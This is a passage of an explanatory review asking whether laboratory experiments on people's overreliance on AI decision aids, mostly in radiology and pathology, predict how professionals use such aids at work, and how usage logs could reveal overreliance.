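# Whether laboratory overreliance findings predict behavior with deployed AI decision aids

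## What do overreliance experiments measure, and what would it take for them to predict practice?

An AI decision aid is a program that advises a person who has to make a decision, such as whether a scan shows a tumor or whether a price is fair. Overreliance means following wrong advice from the aid when the person could have done better without it. In a British laboratory study of mammogram reading published in July 2026, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*. In a prospective study described the same month in Hall's (2026) *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, general radiologists working with AI raised their cancer detection rate to about that of breast specialists. Do experiments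 like the British one predict what happens when people use such aids at work?

The two mammography results are compatible. The British figures come from cases the AI got wrong. Of the 60 mammograms in that test set, the AI result was a false negative for 14 and a false positive for 14 (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). A cancer detection rate also covers the cases the AI got right. An aid can badly mislead people when it fails and still improve their work on average, so it matters which cases an experiment counts.

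### The standard experiment

Most overreliance experiments borrow their design from research on how people take advice from one another. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes this design as the judge-advisor framework, in which a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor", here an AI, and decides what to do with it.

Researchers start with cases whose correct answers they know and attach advice to each one, making sure that some of the advice is wrong. They can write the wrong advice themselves (a seeded error), or they can run a real model and select cases so that it is wrong on a chosen share of them. A participant looks at a case and, in most studies, records a first answer. The participant then sees the advice and gives a final answer.

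Experiments record a person's answer before showing them the computer's because people can agree with a computer without relying on it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) reports that in one hospital rollout of an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), radiologists diagnosed a clot on 84.1% of the scans the AI flagged and found none on 97.2% of the scans it cleared. These are agreement rates, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the aid's output. From these rates alone, we can't tell how often the AI was wrong or what the radiologists would have concluded without it.

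Researchers can measure reliance better when they know what a person answered before seeing the AI's advice. The switch fraction is the share of cases in which people change their answer to the AI's. For numerical estimates, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moved toward the advice divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

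Automation bias is the tendency to use a computer's output in place of one's own search and judgment. A participant who must commit to an answer before seeing the advice has already done the search, so this kind of experiment may well understate automation bias in workplaces where the aid shows its output together with the case.

Language models fit the design less easily because a conversation has no single moment when a person accepts or rejects advice, and a reply may be partly right. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measures such as how much of a model's text remains in the user's final draft. These measure adoption, so someone still has to establish whether the adopted part was wrong.

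### Kinds of error, and how common the condition is

Automation bias shows up as errors when the aid's output is wrong. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, for example recalling a healthy woman for more tests because the aid flagged her scan. An omission error is missing something because the aid did not flag it, as with the cancers in the British study. Underreliance, the opposite failure, is rejecting or ignoring correct advice.

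How much a person should trust an aid depends on prevalence, the share of cases that have the condition. Suppose an aid correctly flags 90% of cases with a disease and wrongly flags 10% of cases without it. In a test set of 1,000 cases where half have the disease, it produces 450 correct flags and 50 false ones. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that have the condition, is 90%. In a population where 1% have the disease, 1,000 cases yield 9 correct flags and 99 false ones, so the positive predictive value falls to about 8%. Accepting nearly every flag would be sensible in the test set but reckless in this population. Test sets usually contain far more disease than a screening clinic sees, because a sample of 60 cases would otherwise include too few with the disease to be informative. Reasonable behavior in the laboratory may therefore be a poor guide to reasonable behavior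 at work.

### Four outcomes

A person can follow or reject advice that is either right or wrong, which gives four possible outcomes. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, counted all four in an experiment on used-car prices. They showed 240 people in Germany and Austria, none of them car dealers or appraisers, 16 listings each with photographs and specifications, and asked whether the price was reasonable or too high. Advice from the language model GPT-5.1 appeared beside each listing. The model actually made the mistakes participants saw, but the researchers chose the listings so that it was right on exactly three quarters of them, according to three automotive experts.

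| Share of all trials | Advice right (75%) | Advice wrong (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Participant followed it | 54.2% | 15.3% |
| Participant rejected it | 20.8% (underreliance) | 9.7% |

Participants overrode the model's advice on 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides were mistakes. They were right on 63.9% of trials, but would have been right on 75% if they had followed the advice every time.

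It would be easy to conclude that these people relied on the AI too little, and in total they did. But look down the columns. When the advice was right they rejected it 28% of the time; when it was wrong they followed it 61% of the time. Rejected good advice outnumbers accepted bad advice only because good advice was three times as common. If the two rates stayed put, the balance would tip at an accuracy of about 69%. With an aid that is right half the time, wrong advice followed would make up 31% of trials and right advice rejected 14%. With an aid that is right 95% of the time, the figures would be 3% and 26%. (The rates would probably not stay put for long in a workplace, where people find out how often an aid is wrong. Participants in this experiment received no feedback.)

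The 15.3% is also only an upper limit on overreliance in the strict sense. Mishra and colleagues showed the advice together with the listing and took no first answer, so some of the participants who followed wrong advice would have made the same mistake alone. Researchers disagree about whether to count such cases. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how studies measure reliance, distinguish a traditional approach, which counts every acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, from a newer one that looks only at cases where the first answer and the advice differed in correctness. The newer approach uses two ratios:

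- Relative self-reliance: among cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.
- Relative AI reliance: among cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.

One minus relative self-reliance is the measure closest to overreliance as defined here. It is almost impossible to obtain outside an experiment, because few workplaces record what a person thought before seeing the advice.

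### Four things a laboratory study might predict

A laboratory study might predict practice in at least four ways. It might predict that an effect exists, meaning that some people at work will follow wrong advice on cases they would otherwise have got right. It might predict the effect's direction, for instance that users will err by accepting too much advice rather than by rejecting too much. It might also predict the effect's size, or what strengthens or weakens it, such as time pressure, experience or the way a screen presents the advice.

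The existence of overreliance is the easiest of these to confirm, because a few well-documented cases are enough. Direction is harder. As the car-price arithmetic shows, people who behave identically can make mostly errors of overreliance with a poor aid and mostly errors of underreliance with a good one.

Economists have argued for years over whether laboratory experiments predict the size of an effect in practice or only its direction. *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (Kessler and Vesterlund, 2015) sets out the conditions for each, using a framework from Armin Falk and James Heckman. In that framework, an outcome is Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ), where X₁ is the factor the experimenter varies and the other terms are everything else that affects the outcome. For overreliance, Y might be the error rate, X₁ the presence of wrong advice, and the other terms factors such as workload,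 stakes and the aid's track record. The size of an effect carries over only if f is separable in X₁, meaning that the effect of wrong advice does not depend on the other factors, and Y is linear in X₁. For the direction to carry over, Y only has to move consistently one way as X₁ changes, without the other factors reversing the relationship.

Kessler and Vesterlund use the example of the winner's curse, the tendency of the winning bidder in an auction to have overestimated what the item is worth. In experiments with students, adding bidders raised the seller's revenue. Kessler and Vesterlund expect the same among oil company executives, but by a different amount. They add that most laboratory studies were designed to establish the direction of an effect, not its size, and that Steven Levitt and John List, prominent critics of laboratory evidence, had granted that the qualitative findings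 probably generalize.

This defense of laboratory economics is fair, but a hospital also needs to know the size of the effect. Its decision to buy an AI system may depend on whether readers miss one in three of the cancers the AI overlooks or one in a hundred. Separability also seems very unlikely to hold for overreliance, because every experiment that finds that some feature strengthens or weakens the effect is evidence that its size changes with other factors.

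A cue that increases overreliance in an experiment may not do so in practice if the experiment made the cue uninformative. In half of their conditions, Mishra and colleagues also showed participants what the model concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. When the two assessments agreed, seeing them raised the rate at which participants followed right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut the rate at which they rejected wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Seeing them changed almost nothing when they disagreed. Agreement may well persuade people elsewhere too, but it is less certain that it would mislead them, because the researchers had fixed the model's accuracy at 75% whether or not the assessments agreed. If advice from a deployed system is more likely to be right when the assessments agree, people would be correct to take agreement as a good sign.

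### What separates the laboratory from the workplace

In *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, List (2026) names three features of a study that can change how people behave: how they came to take part, the environment the researcher created, and their knowledge that someone is watching. Using real professionals removes only part of the problem. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues describe the British mammography study, whose ten National Health Service readers had a median of 14 years' experience but read with equipment tracking their eyes. According to List, people who know they are being watched care more about what an observer would think and less about convenience. That should make them more careful than usual, so the laboratory would understate overreliance. But a test set full of AI errors, with no patient waiting for the result, could distort behavior in some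 other way, and it is hard to say in advance which effect will be larger.

List concludes that laboratory experiments are worth keeping because they and field experiments estimate different quantities, and a research program needs both. The case for laboratory experiments is unusually strong for overreliance, since researchers can give a radiologist a deliberately wrong reading of an old scan but could hardly do so when a patient's care depends on it.

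Even laboratory experiments on the same question can give different results. List cites a study in which Huber and colleagues randomly assigned thousands of participants to different research designs, all testing whether competition affects moral behavior. The results varied between designs by about 1.6 times the average sampling error. AI systems also keep changing, which adds another source of variation. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating a single study as evidence about one configuration of model, task and users, not about AI in general.

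### How well psychology's laboratory results travel

Gregory Mitchell's *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (2012) compared laboratory and field effects in psychology, using 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies). The overall correlation between laboratory and field effects was .71, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was .89 in industrial-organizational psychology, the study of people at work, and .53 in social psychology (Jarrett, 2012, *Do psychology findings replicate outside the lab?*). About 14% of laboratory effects changed sign in the field. In industrial-organizational psychology, only 2 of 71 did (Fradera, 2012, *How do occupational psychology lab experiments hold up in the real world?*). Mitchell found that 22.7% of small laboratory effects reversed in the field, compared with 2.6% of large ones.

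This is moderately good news for overreliance research, which studies behavior at work and has found effects that are not small, such as the 32-point drop among mammogram readers. But the research also draws on the psychology of advice and persuasion, which is closer to the social psychology whose lab findings held up poorly in the field. Even within the psychology of work, lab findings on some topics, such as performance evaluation, held up worse than others.

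A high correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it does not measure whether effects are the same size in both settings. If every field effect were half its laboratory counterpart, the correlation would be 1, but every prediction of size would be wrong. Jarrett notes that the sizes often did differ greatly. Selection is also a problem, since the comparison includes only topics that researchers have studied in both settings. Coppock and Green (2015) found a similar rank correlation, .73, in parallel laboratory and field experiments, but warned that ad hoc pairing and selective reporting may have distorted it.

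### Who and what the reliance studies tested

Raees and Papangelis started from 729 search results and kept 22 peer-reviewed studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance. Most were recent studies from human-computer interaction conferences. Seven of the 22 used a simulated AI system instead of a real one.

Simulating an AI aid lets an experimenter decide exactly when the advice is wrong. But real models do not make mistakes at random. A model may fail on the same unclear cases that people get wrong, where a user is unlikely to notice, or on a case that any person would get right. In a simulation, the designer chooses the mistakes, and how often participants catch them depends on that choice.

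The participants are a larger worry. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers (people who do small online tasks for pay), and only two tested people with expertise in the task's domain or in AI. In 45% of the studies, the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise. Most of the 22 studies measured one-off encounters, so they provide little evidence about people who have used the same aid every day for a year. This sample of studies is narrow and leaves out much of the research in medicine and aviation.

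## How much do professionals follow wrong advice in laboratory and vignette studies?

Medical researchers have run overreliance experiments on the people who would use the aids at work, most often radiologists. The results vary widely. In one study, professionals switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 7% of decisions. In another, accuracy was up to 60 percentage points lower when the advice was wrong than when it was right. In the largest experiment, radiologists gave the AI too little weight.

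### How far accuracy falls

The 60-point figure comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard classification that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw a suggested category for every image, presented as the output of an AI system but in fact simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

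| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, got fewer than half the mammograms right when the AI's suggestion was wrong, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

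These differences overstate the harm from wrong advice because they compare it with right advice. Dratsch and colleagues didn't test the radiologists without suggestions, so we don't know how well they would have done alone. Suppose the inexperienced group would have got 60% of the mammograms right unaided. Then right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40, which together make up the 60-point difference.

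In the British mammography study, Taib and colleagues had readers interpret the mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI that marked suspicious regions and scored each out of 100. The share of cancers found by the same readers on the same images fell from 71% to 39%.

The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. On the 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked, readers' median specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. The AI's scores may have reassured worried readers, even though the marks counted as false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI marked three regions, scoring two at 35 and one at 10. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on it when reading alone, but only two did so with the AI.

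Some of the 32 points could also come from a change in the readers' willingness to recall women. Everyone read without AI first and with AI second. If readers had become less willing to recall women by the second round, they would have found fewer cancers and cleared more healthy women, which is what happened in these two groups of cases. This probably doesn't explain all 32 points, since the fall in cancers found was much larger than the rise in healthy women cleared.

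Eye-tracking showed that in cases where the AI had missed a cancer, readers paused on parts of the image slightly less often than when reading alone, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. In cases with false alarms, their pauses were slightly shorter, 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Correct suggestions did not change these patterns. In Hall's account, Taib and colleagues conclude that readers searched less when the AI failed to mark the right place and so left lesions undetected. Reduced searching seems unlikely to explain the whole effect, because pauses became about 6% less frequent while the share of cancers found fell by almost half. Readers may well have looked at some of these cancers and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them.

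In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues measured how often radiologists adopted a wrong answer, a more direct measure of overreliance than a difference in accuracy. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, with AI, and with AI plus a heatmap of the image regions behind its recommendation. The researchers deliberately made some recommendations wrong. When radiologists saw the recommendation first, they followed wrong ones in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%), according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. When they gave their own opinion first, they abandoned a correct opinion for a wrong recommendation in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%).

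Those two figures are surprisingly close. Committing to an answer first made hardly any difference here, though six radiologists are too few to settle the matter. The result is surprising because people might be expected to defend an answer they have already given. If they did, experiments that record a first answer would greatly understate automation bias.

Heatmaps cut both rates by about half, to 17.8% and 17.2%, but they are unlikely to be a dependable safeguard. Dratsch and colleagues' simulated system also displayed a heatmap, and its users did very badly when the system was wrong.

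None of this means that AI made these radiologists worse overall. On the cases that Pesapane and colleagues left unaltered, accuracy rose from 86.2% without help to 90.1% with AI and heatmaps. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* reports a similar benefit from an experiment with 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, and a commercial AI whose errors the researchers had not planted. Readers had a higher average AUC with the AI than without it. (AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen case with the disease as more suspicious than a randomly chosen case without it.)

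### Experience and time pressure

In the mammography experiments, experience usually reduced overreliance without eliminating it. In the study by Pesapane and colleagues, inexperienced readers followed wrong advice 41.7% of the time when they saw it first, compared with 30.0% for the most experienced readers.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) found a sharper difference in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, on 20 brain scans. They read each scan once with a commercial AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. The researchers first showed them five correct detections to build their trust in the AI, then a set of scans, half of which had at least one false alarm.

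Kim and colleagues compared each reader's ratings with and without the AI for the arteries that it wrongly flagged. The three least experienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 ratings without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. They also recommended follow-up MRI scans 21 times with the AI and 9 times without it. Board-certified radiologists were certain that there was no aneurysm in 18 ratings without the AI and 14 with it, a difference that could be chance. For the three specialists in brain imaging, the number was 19 both with and without the AI.

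The inexperienced readers also gained the most from the AI. The share of aneurysms they found rose from 69% to 100%. The share of aneurysm-free patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, though that drop could be due to chance. All three groups read faster with the AI. If a hospital withheld the AI from junior staff to protect them from false alarms, they would also lose the improvement in detection.

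Two of the nine radiologists told the researchers that they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. This differs from automation bias because the doctor follows the aid without believing it, but the two would look the same in a hospital's records.

The 7% figure comes from *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 28 pathology professionals estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with estimates from a working AI model. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a particular DNA test.

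In 67 of the 560 decisions made with AI, a participant switched to the AI's side of the 25% line. Of these switches, 29 were from wrong to right and 38 (7% of the 560 decisions) were from right to wrong. Rosbach and colleagues cite an earlier review by Goddard and colleagues that found rates of 6% to 11% in other medical fields.

Some of these switches might have happened without any AI. Estimating the proportion of tumor cells by eye is difficult, and a pathologist who repeats the task two weeks later could easily land on the other side of the threshold by chance. No group in the experiment made the estimates twice without AI, so we can't tell how many switches were due to chance. The AI made the estimates more accurate on average, though it slightly worsened the balance of decisions at the threshold. Without a time limit, the mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7.

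Participants had a ten-second countdown for half the images. There were 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it, but the resulting errors were larger under time pressure, missing the true percentage by 27.8 points on average compared with 19.4. This difference is weak evidence because there were only 19 errors in each condition. Across all decisions, the countdown also raised participants' reliance on the AI from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 0 means ignoring its estimate and 1 means adopting it. That result is based on far more decisions.

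Rosbach and colleagues point out that a countdown poorly imitates the time pressure of actual work, which usually comes from having too many cases. A busy pathologist can spend longer on a difficult image and hurry through an easy one, which the experiment did not allow.

### Does feedback correct the mistake?

Reliance experiments often don't tell participants whether their answers were right, so critics can reasonably object that people at work would learn from their mistakes. In two experiments, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (*Doctors vs. Algorithms*, 2026) gave 223 physicians feedback after every decision.

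Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity, but the labels were unrelated to the drug's effect. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately found out whether the patient had recovered.

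The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labeled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct answer for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. Their average ratings were 69.5 for the highly sensitive patients and 51 for the others.

In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, patients recovered 70% of the time with or without the drug, so the correct effectiveness rating was 0. Physicians still gave it to 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among anonymous internet users, so medical training apparently did little to prevent it.

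Part of the reason may be that the advice affected what the physicians learned. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, leaving too few untreated to show how many would have recovered anyway. A workplace aid can also limit what its users learn. If a radiologist clears a scan because the AI did not flag it, nobody orders the test that would have revealed the cancer.

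But this can't fully excuse the physicians. In the first experiment, they could see that about 70% of treated patients recovered in both groups. In the second, most of them left many "low sensitivity" patients untreated and saw those patients recover just as often.

Vinas and colleagues concede that they cannot entirely rule out that the physicians were sensible to defer to the AI. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no medical histories to consult, and were not told whether anyone had validated the AI. Doctors are also trained to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This is a fair defense of how the physicians treated the first few patients, but a weaker one of how they rated the drug after 60 patients.

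### The largest experiment found too little reliance

For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists, more than three times as many as the imaging studies by Dratsch, Taib, Pesapane and Kim combined. The radiologists estimated the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019. The radiologists saw its real predictions, including its mistakes. Before starting, they looked at 50 example cases and figures on the AI's accuracy.

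The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and fell when the AI was unsure.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence. The model expresses probabilities as odds, so 50% is 1 to 1 and 75% is 3 to 1.

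log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the AI's prediction is among patients with the condition than among patients without it. A perfect reasoner would give full weight to both the AI's evidence (b = 1) and their own (d = 1). Agarwal and colleagues estimated that b was 0.26 and d was 0.88 for radiologists, who therefore gave the AI's evidence far less weight than their own. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

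To see how these errors work, suppose that 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the chance at 50%. The AI then gives 25%, meaning that a quarter of all patients with that score have the condition. What should the radiologist conclude?

If the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's, perhaps because it comes from a blood test, a score of 25% should make the radiologist more confident that the condition is present. The score is well above the 10% base rate and triples the odds from 1:9 to 1:3. The radiologist should therefore triple their own odds from 1:1 to 3:1, raising their probability from 50% to 75%. With a weight of 0.26, they multiply their odds by only 3^0.26, or about 1.33, so they raise their estimate too little, to 57%.

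Now suppose the AI's score is based on the same X-ray. The shadow that worried the radiologist has already raised that score, and 25% is low for an image with such an obvious shadow. Perhaps only 40% of patients have the condition when the radiologist's estimate is 50% and the AI's is 25%. The radiologist should therefore lower the estimate from 50% to 40%. Someone who treats the two estimates as independent would instead raise it to 57%.

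In the second situation, giving the AI too little weight limits the error. A radiologist who gave it full weight but ignored the overlap would raise their estimate to 75%. Teaching people to trust an accurate AI more could therefore make their judgments worse unless they also learned to ask what information the AI had used that they had not.

The experiment supports this. Agarwal and colleagues measured error as the distance between a radiologist's estimate and the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average error was 0.22. Seeing the AI's prediction reduced the error by 0.095 in cases where ignoring the overlap should still improve estimates, and increased it by 0.042 in cases where ignoring the overlap should make them worse.

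This study also has weaknesses. The researchers used the pooled judgments of five specialists as the correct answers, because most chest conditions have no definitive test, although other definitions gave similar results. They also did not preregister their method of estimating the weights. But the study is closer to practice than most laboratory work. The radiologists used an interface like their usual one and were about as accurate as the doctors who originally diagnosed the patients. Paying a bonus for accuracy did not significantly change the effect of the AI. A later analysis of the same data, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, found that experience did not reliably predict who would benefit from the AI. This is a reason for caution about the clear differences by experience in the smaller studies, some of which had three to five people in a group.

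Agarwal and colleagues define "automation bias" as giving the AI more weight than one's own evidence. The average radiologist in their experiment gave it less. But people who give an AI little weight can still be misled by it, because any weight pulls their judgment the wrong way when the AI is wrong. Even an ideal reasoner would sometimes be misled, because nobody knows in advance which advice is bad. The errors in the other experiments therefore don't prove that professionals trust AI too much overall. In the pathology study, for example, participants gave the AI's estimates slightly less weight (0.44) than their own (0.55).

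### Why the estimates run from 7% to 60 points

| Study | Wrong advice | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Simulated | Cases with right advice and cases with wrong advice | Accuracy 37 to 60 points lower |
| Taib and colleagues | A commercial AI's misses | The same cancers with and without AI | Cancers found down 32 points |
| Pesapane and colleagues | Deliberately altered | Wrong recommendations followed, as a share of all wrong ones | 34% to 36% |
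| Kim and colleagues | A commercial AI's false alarms | The same arteries with and without AI | Confident negatives down 40 points among inexperienced readers, unchanged among specialists |
| Rosbach and colleagues | A working model's errors | Switches from right to wrong, as a share of all decisions with AI | 7% |

Much of the range comes from the choice of measure. For example, in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, participants followed 61% of the wrong advice, their accuracy was 33 points lower when the advice was wrong, and they followed wrong advice in 15% of all their decisions.

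The pathology figure looks small partly because its denominator includes all the decisions for which the AI was right. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold in a quarter of the 560 decisions, the 38 harmful switches would be 27% of the decisions in which it could have misled anyone, not far below the 34% to 36% in the study by Pesapane and colleagues.

The AI was wrong in almost half the cases in the British study and half the scans in the aneurysm study. People who notice that many mistakes should become more skeptical, so these experiments might understate how readily someone would follow the rare mistakes of a better aid. But they also give people far more chances to follow wrong advice than a better aid would.

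Trust-building trials probably push the estimates up. Dratsch and colleagues gave their radiologists ten correct suggestions in a row and then, without warning, suggestions that were right 70% of the time. This design imitates an aid that suddenly deteriorates well. Paola Clauser, a radiologist quoted by Hall, warns of that danger after a software update, when experienced staff may have grown used to good results. The design is less suited to imitating an aid whose accuracy was always 70%, because its users would have seen mistakes from the start. Trust-building can't be the whole explanation, since the specialists in the aneurysm study also began with correct examples and then ignored the false alarms.

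The effect of using a simulated AI is harder to determine. The British readers, working alone, missed 29% of the cancers that the real AI missed and wrongly recalled most of the healthy women it wrongly marked, so the AI made many of its mistakes on cases that people also find difficult. Invented advice can be wrong on easier cases, where people are more likely to be right without advice but also more likely to notice the mistake.

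Whether participants record a first opinion may matter less than expected, given the similar rates that Pesapane and colleagues found. In the British and pathology studies, participants also saw the AI's advice weeks after forming their first opinion, so they may not have remembered it, let alone felt committed to it.

A review of this research, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), concludes that the studies reporting harm are one-offs or have weak designs, and that the size and duration of the effects remain unknown. Sánchez is right about the size but too cautious about whether the effect exists, because several independent teams have found professionals following wrong advice from both simulated and real AI.

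### Predictions for practice

These experiments don't support a numerical forecast for any workplace. One reason is prevalence: two thirds of the British mammograms showed cancer, against about 0.4% in a North American screening population. People miss more of what they are looking for as it becomes rarer, as the Harvard vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe notes in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). The experiments do support some predictions about existence, direction and what changes the effect:

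1. Some professionals will follow wrong advice on cases they would have got right alone.
2. When experienced professionals read scans, an aid's misses will do more harm than its false alarms.
3. Less experienced staff will follow wrong advice more often, and will also gain more from right advice.
4. People will give an aid's advice more weight when they are short of time.
5. Seeing outcomes will not reliably teach people that an aid is wrong, especially if its advice determines which outcomes they see.
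6. A good aid will improve average performance or leave it unchanged, even though it causes some new errors.
7. People will often give an accurate aid too little weight, so that a person with the aid does worse than the aid alone.

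## How can records from real use show overreliance?

These predictions are hard to test at work because a typical log stores only the aid's advice and the user's decision. That is enough to calculate an agreement rate or an override rate (the share of recommendations that users reject), but the log doesn't record whether the advice was right or what the user would have decided alone.

### How often would a perfect reader agree?

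Suppose an aid flags 88% of patients who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 86% of those who don't (its specificity). *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* cites a meta-analysis that found these average figures for AI that detects pulmonary embolism. Suppose also that a perfect reader diagnoses 1,000 patients, 15% of whom have the disease, without ever seeing the aid's output.

| | Aid flags | Aid clears |
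|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease (150) | 132 | 18 |
| Patients without it (850) | 119 | 731 |
| Total | 251 | 749 |
| Perfect reader agrees with | 132 of 251 (53%) | 731 of 749 (98%) |

This reader agrees with 98% of the aid's negatives without relying on it at all. Someone who copied every output would agree with 100%, so the two differ on only 18 of the 749 negatives. Even agreement on exactly 731 of the 749 is ambiguous, because a reader with that rate may have caught all 18 cases the aid missed, or may have missed all 18 and wrongly diagnosed 18 healthy patients.

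Agreement with positives can be more informative. If only about 53% of the 251 flags were correct, a reader who accepted 84% of the flags, or 211, must have accepted at least 79 false ones. But this calculation requires knowing the aid's accuracy among the patients in question, and a published average may be badly off. In the pulmonary embolism rollout, radiologists did accept 84% of the flags, but the AI flagged about 11% of scans, half as many as an aid with the average error rates would have flagged there, so its flags were probably correct much more than 53% of the time.

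Prevalence matters here too: at 1%, the perfect reader would reject 94% of the same aid's flags.

### The same override rate, opposite faults

Override rates have the same problem. Imagine two radiologists at different hospitals who each receive 1,000 recommendations and override 100 of them.

| | Radiologist A | Radiologist B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations received | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 100 | 20 |
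| Right recommendations overridden | 0 | 80 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 100 | 0 |

Radiologist A never rejects good advice but follows half of the bad advice. Radiologist B rejects all of the bad advice but also rejects 80 correct recommendations. A manager who saw only their override rates would think they used their aids in the same way.

The example works because the aids differ in accuracy. Every override rejects either wrong advice or right advice, which leads to a simple identity:

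wrong advice followed − right advice rejected = wrong advice received − overrides

For radiologist A, both sides equal 100, and for radiologist B, they equal −80. The equation also holds in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, where 15.3% minus 20.8% equals 25% minus 30.5%. So we can tell from an override rate and the aid's error rate whether a person follows bad advice more often than they reject good advice, but not how often they do either. Someone who overrides as often as the aid is wrong could be making no mistakes or many of both kinds.

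Two users of the same aid can also face different error rates because they see different cases. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes a child-welfare hotline where calls go to workers by shift and the types of calls vary with the time of day and week. A worker on the night shift might override the aid more often simply because it makes more errors on night calls.

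### What better designs add

Recording a person's opinion before they see the AI's advice would help show overreliance. A few studies of real patients have separate human and AI readings, including ScreenTrustCAD, a study of Swedish breast screening. But *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when the first opinion and the advice agree, researchers can't infer whether the person relied on the advice. Researchers who work with ordinary records have several other ways to recover the missing facts.

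| Design | Was the advice wrong? | What would the person have done without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Reviewers decide | Unknown |
| Patient outcomes | Known for some patients | Unknown |
| Randomized or staggered rollout | Unknown unless someone checks | Estimated from decisions made without the aid |
| Accidental software faults | Known only relative to the intended advice | Estimated from cases that the fault spared |
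| Seeded errors in live work | Known | Estimated from cases with different advice |

#### Expert review

Experts can review patients' records to judge whether the advice was right. But McCoy, Thomas and colleagues (2015) observe in *Clinical Decision Support Alert Appropriateness* that most studies of clinical alerts have examined only whether doctors' overrides were justified. Those studies can find underreliance but not overreliance, which occurs when doctors accept wrong advice.

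Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewed both the alerts that doctors followed and those they overrode. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse examined 382 medication alerts from the emergency department of a hospital in Seoul. They judged 354 of the alerts wrong for the patient. Doctors rightly overrode 340 of these and wrongly followed 8, and the reviewers could not classify the other 6 responses. Of the 28 alerts judged right, doctors followed 13 and overrode 15.

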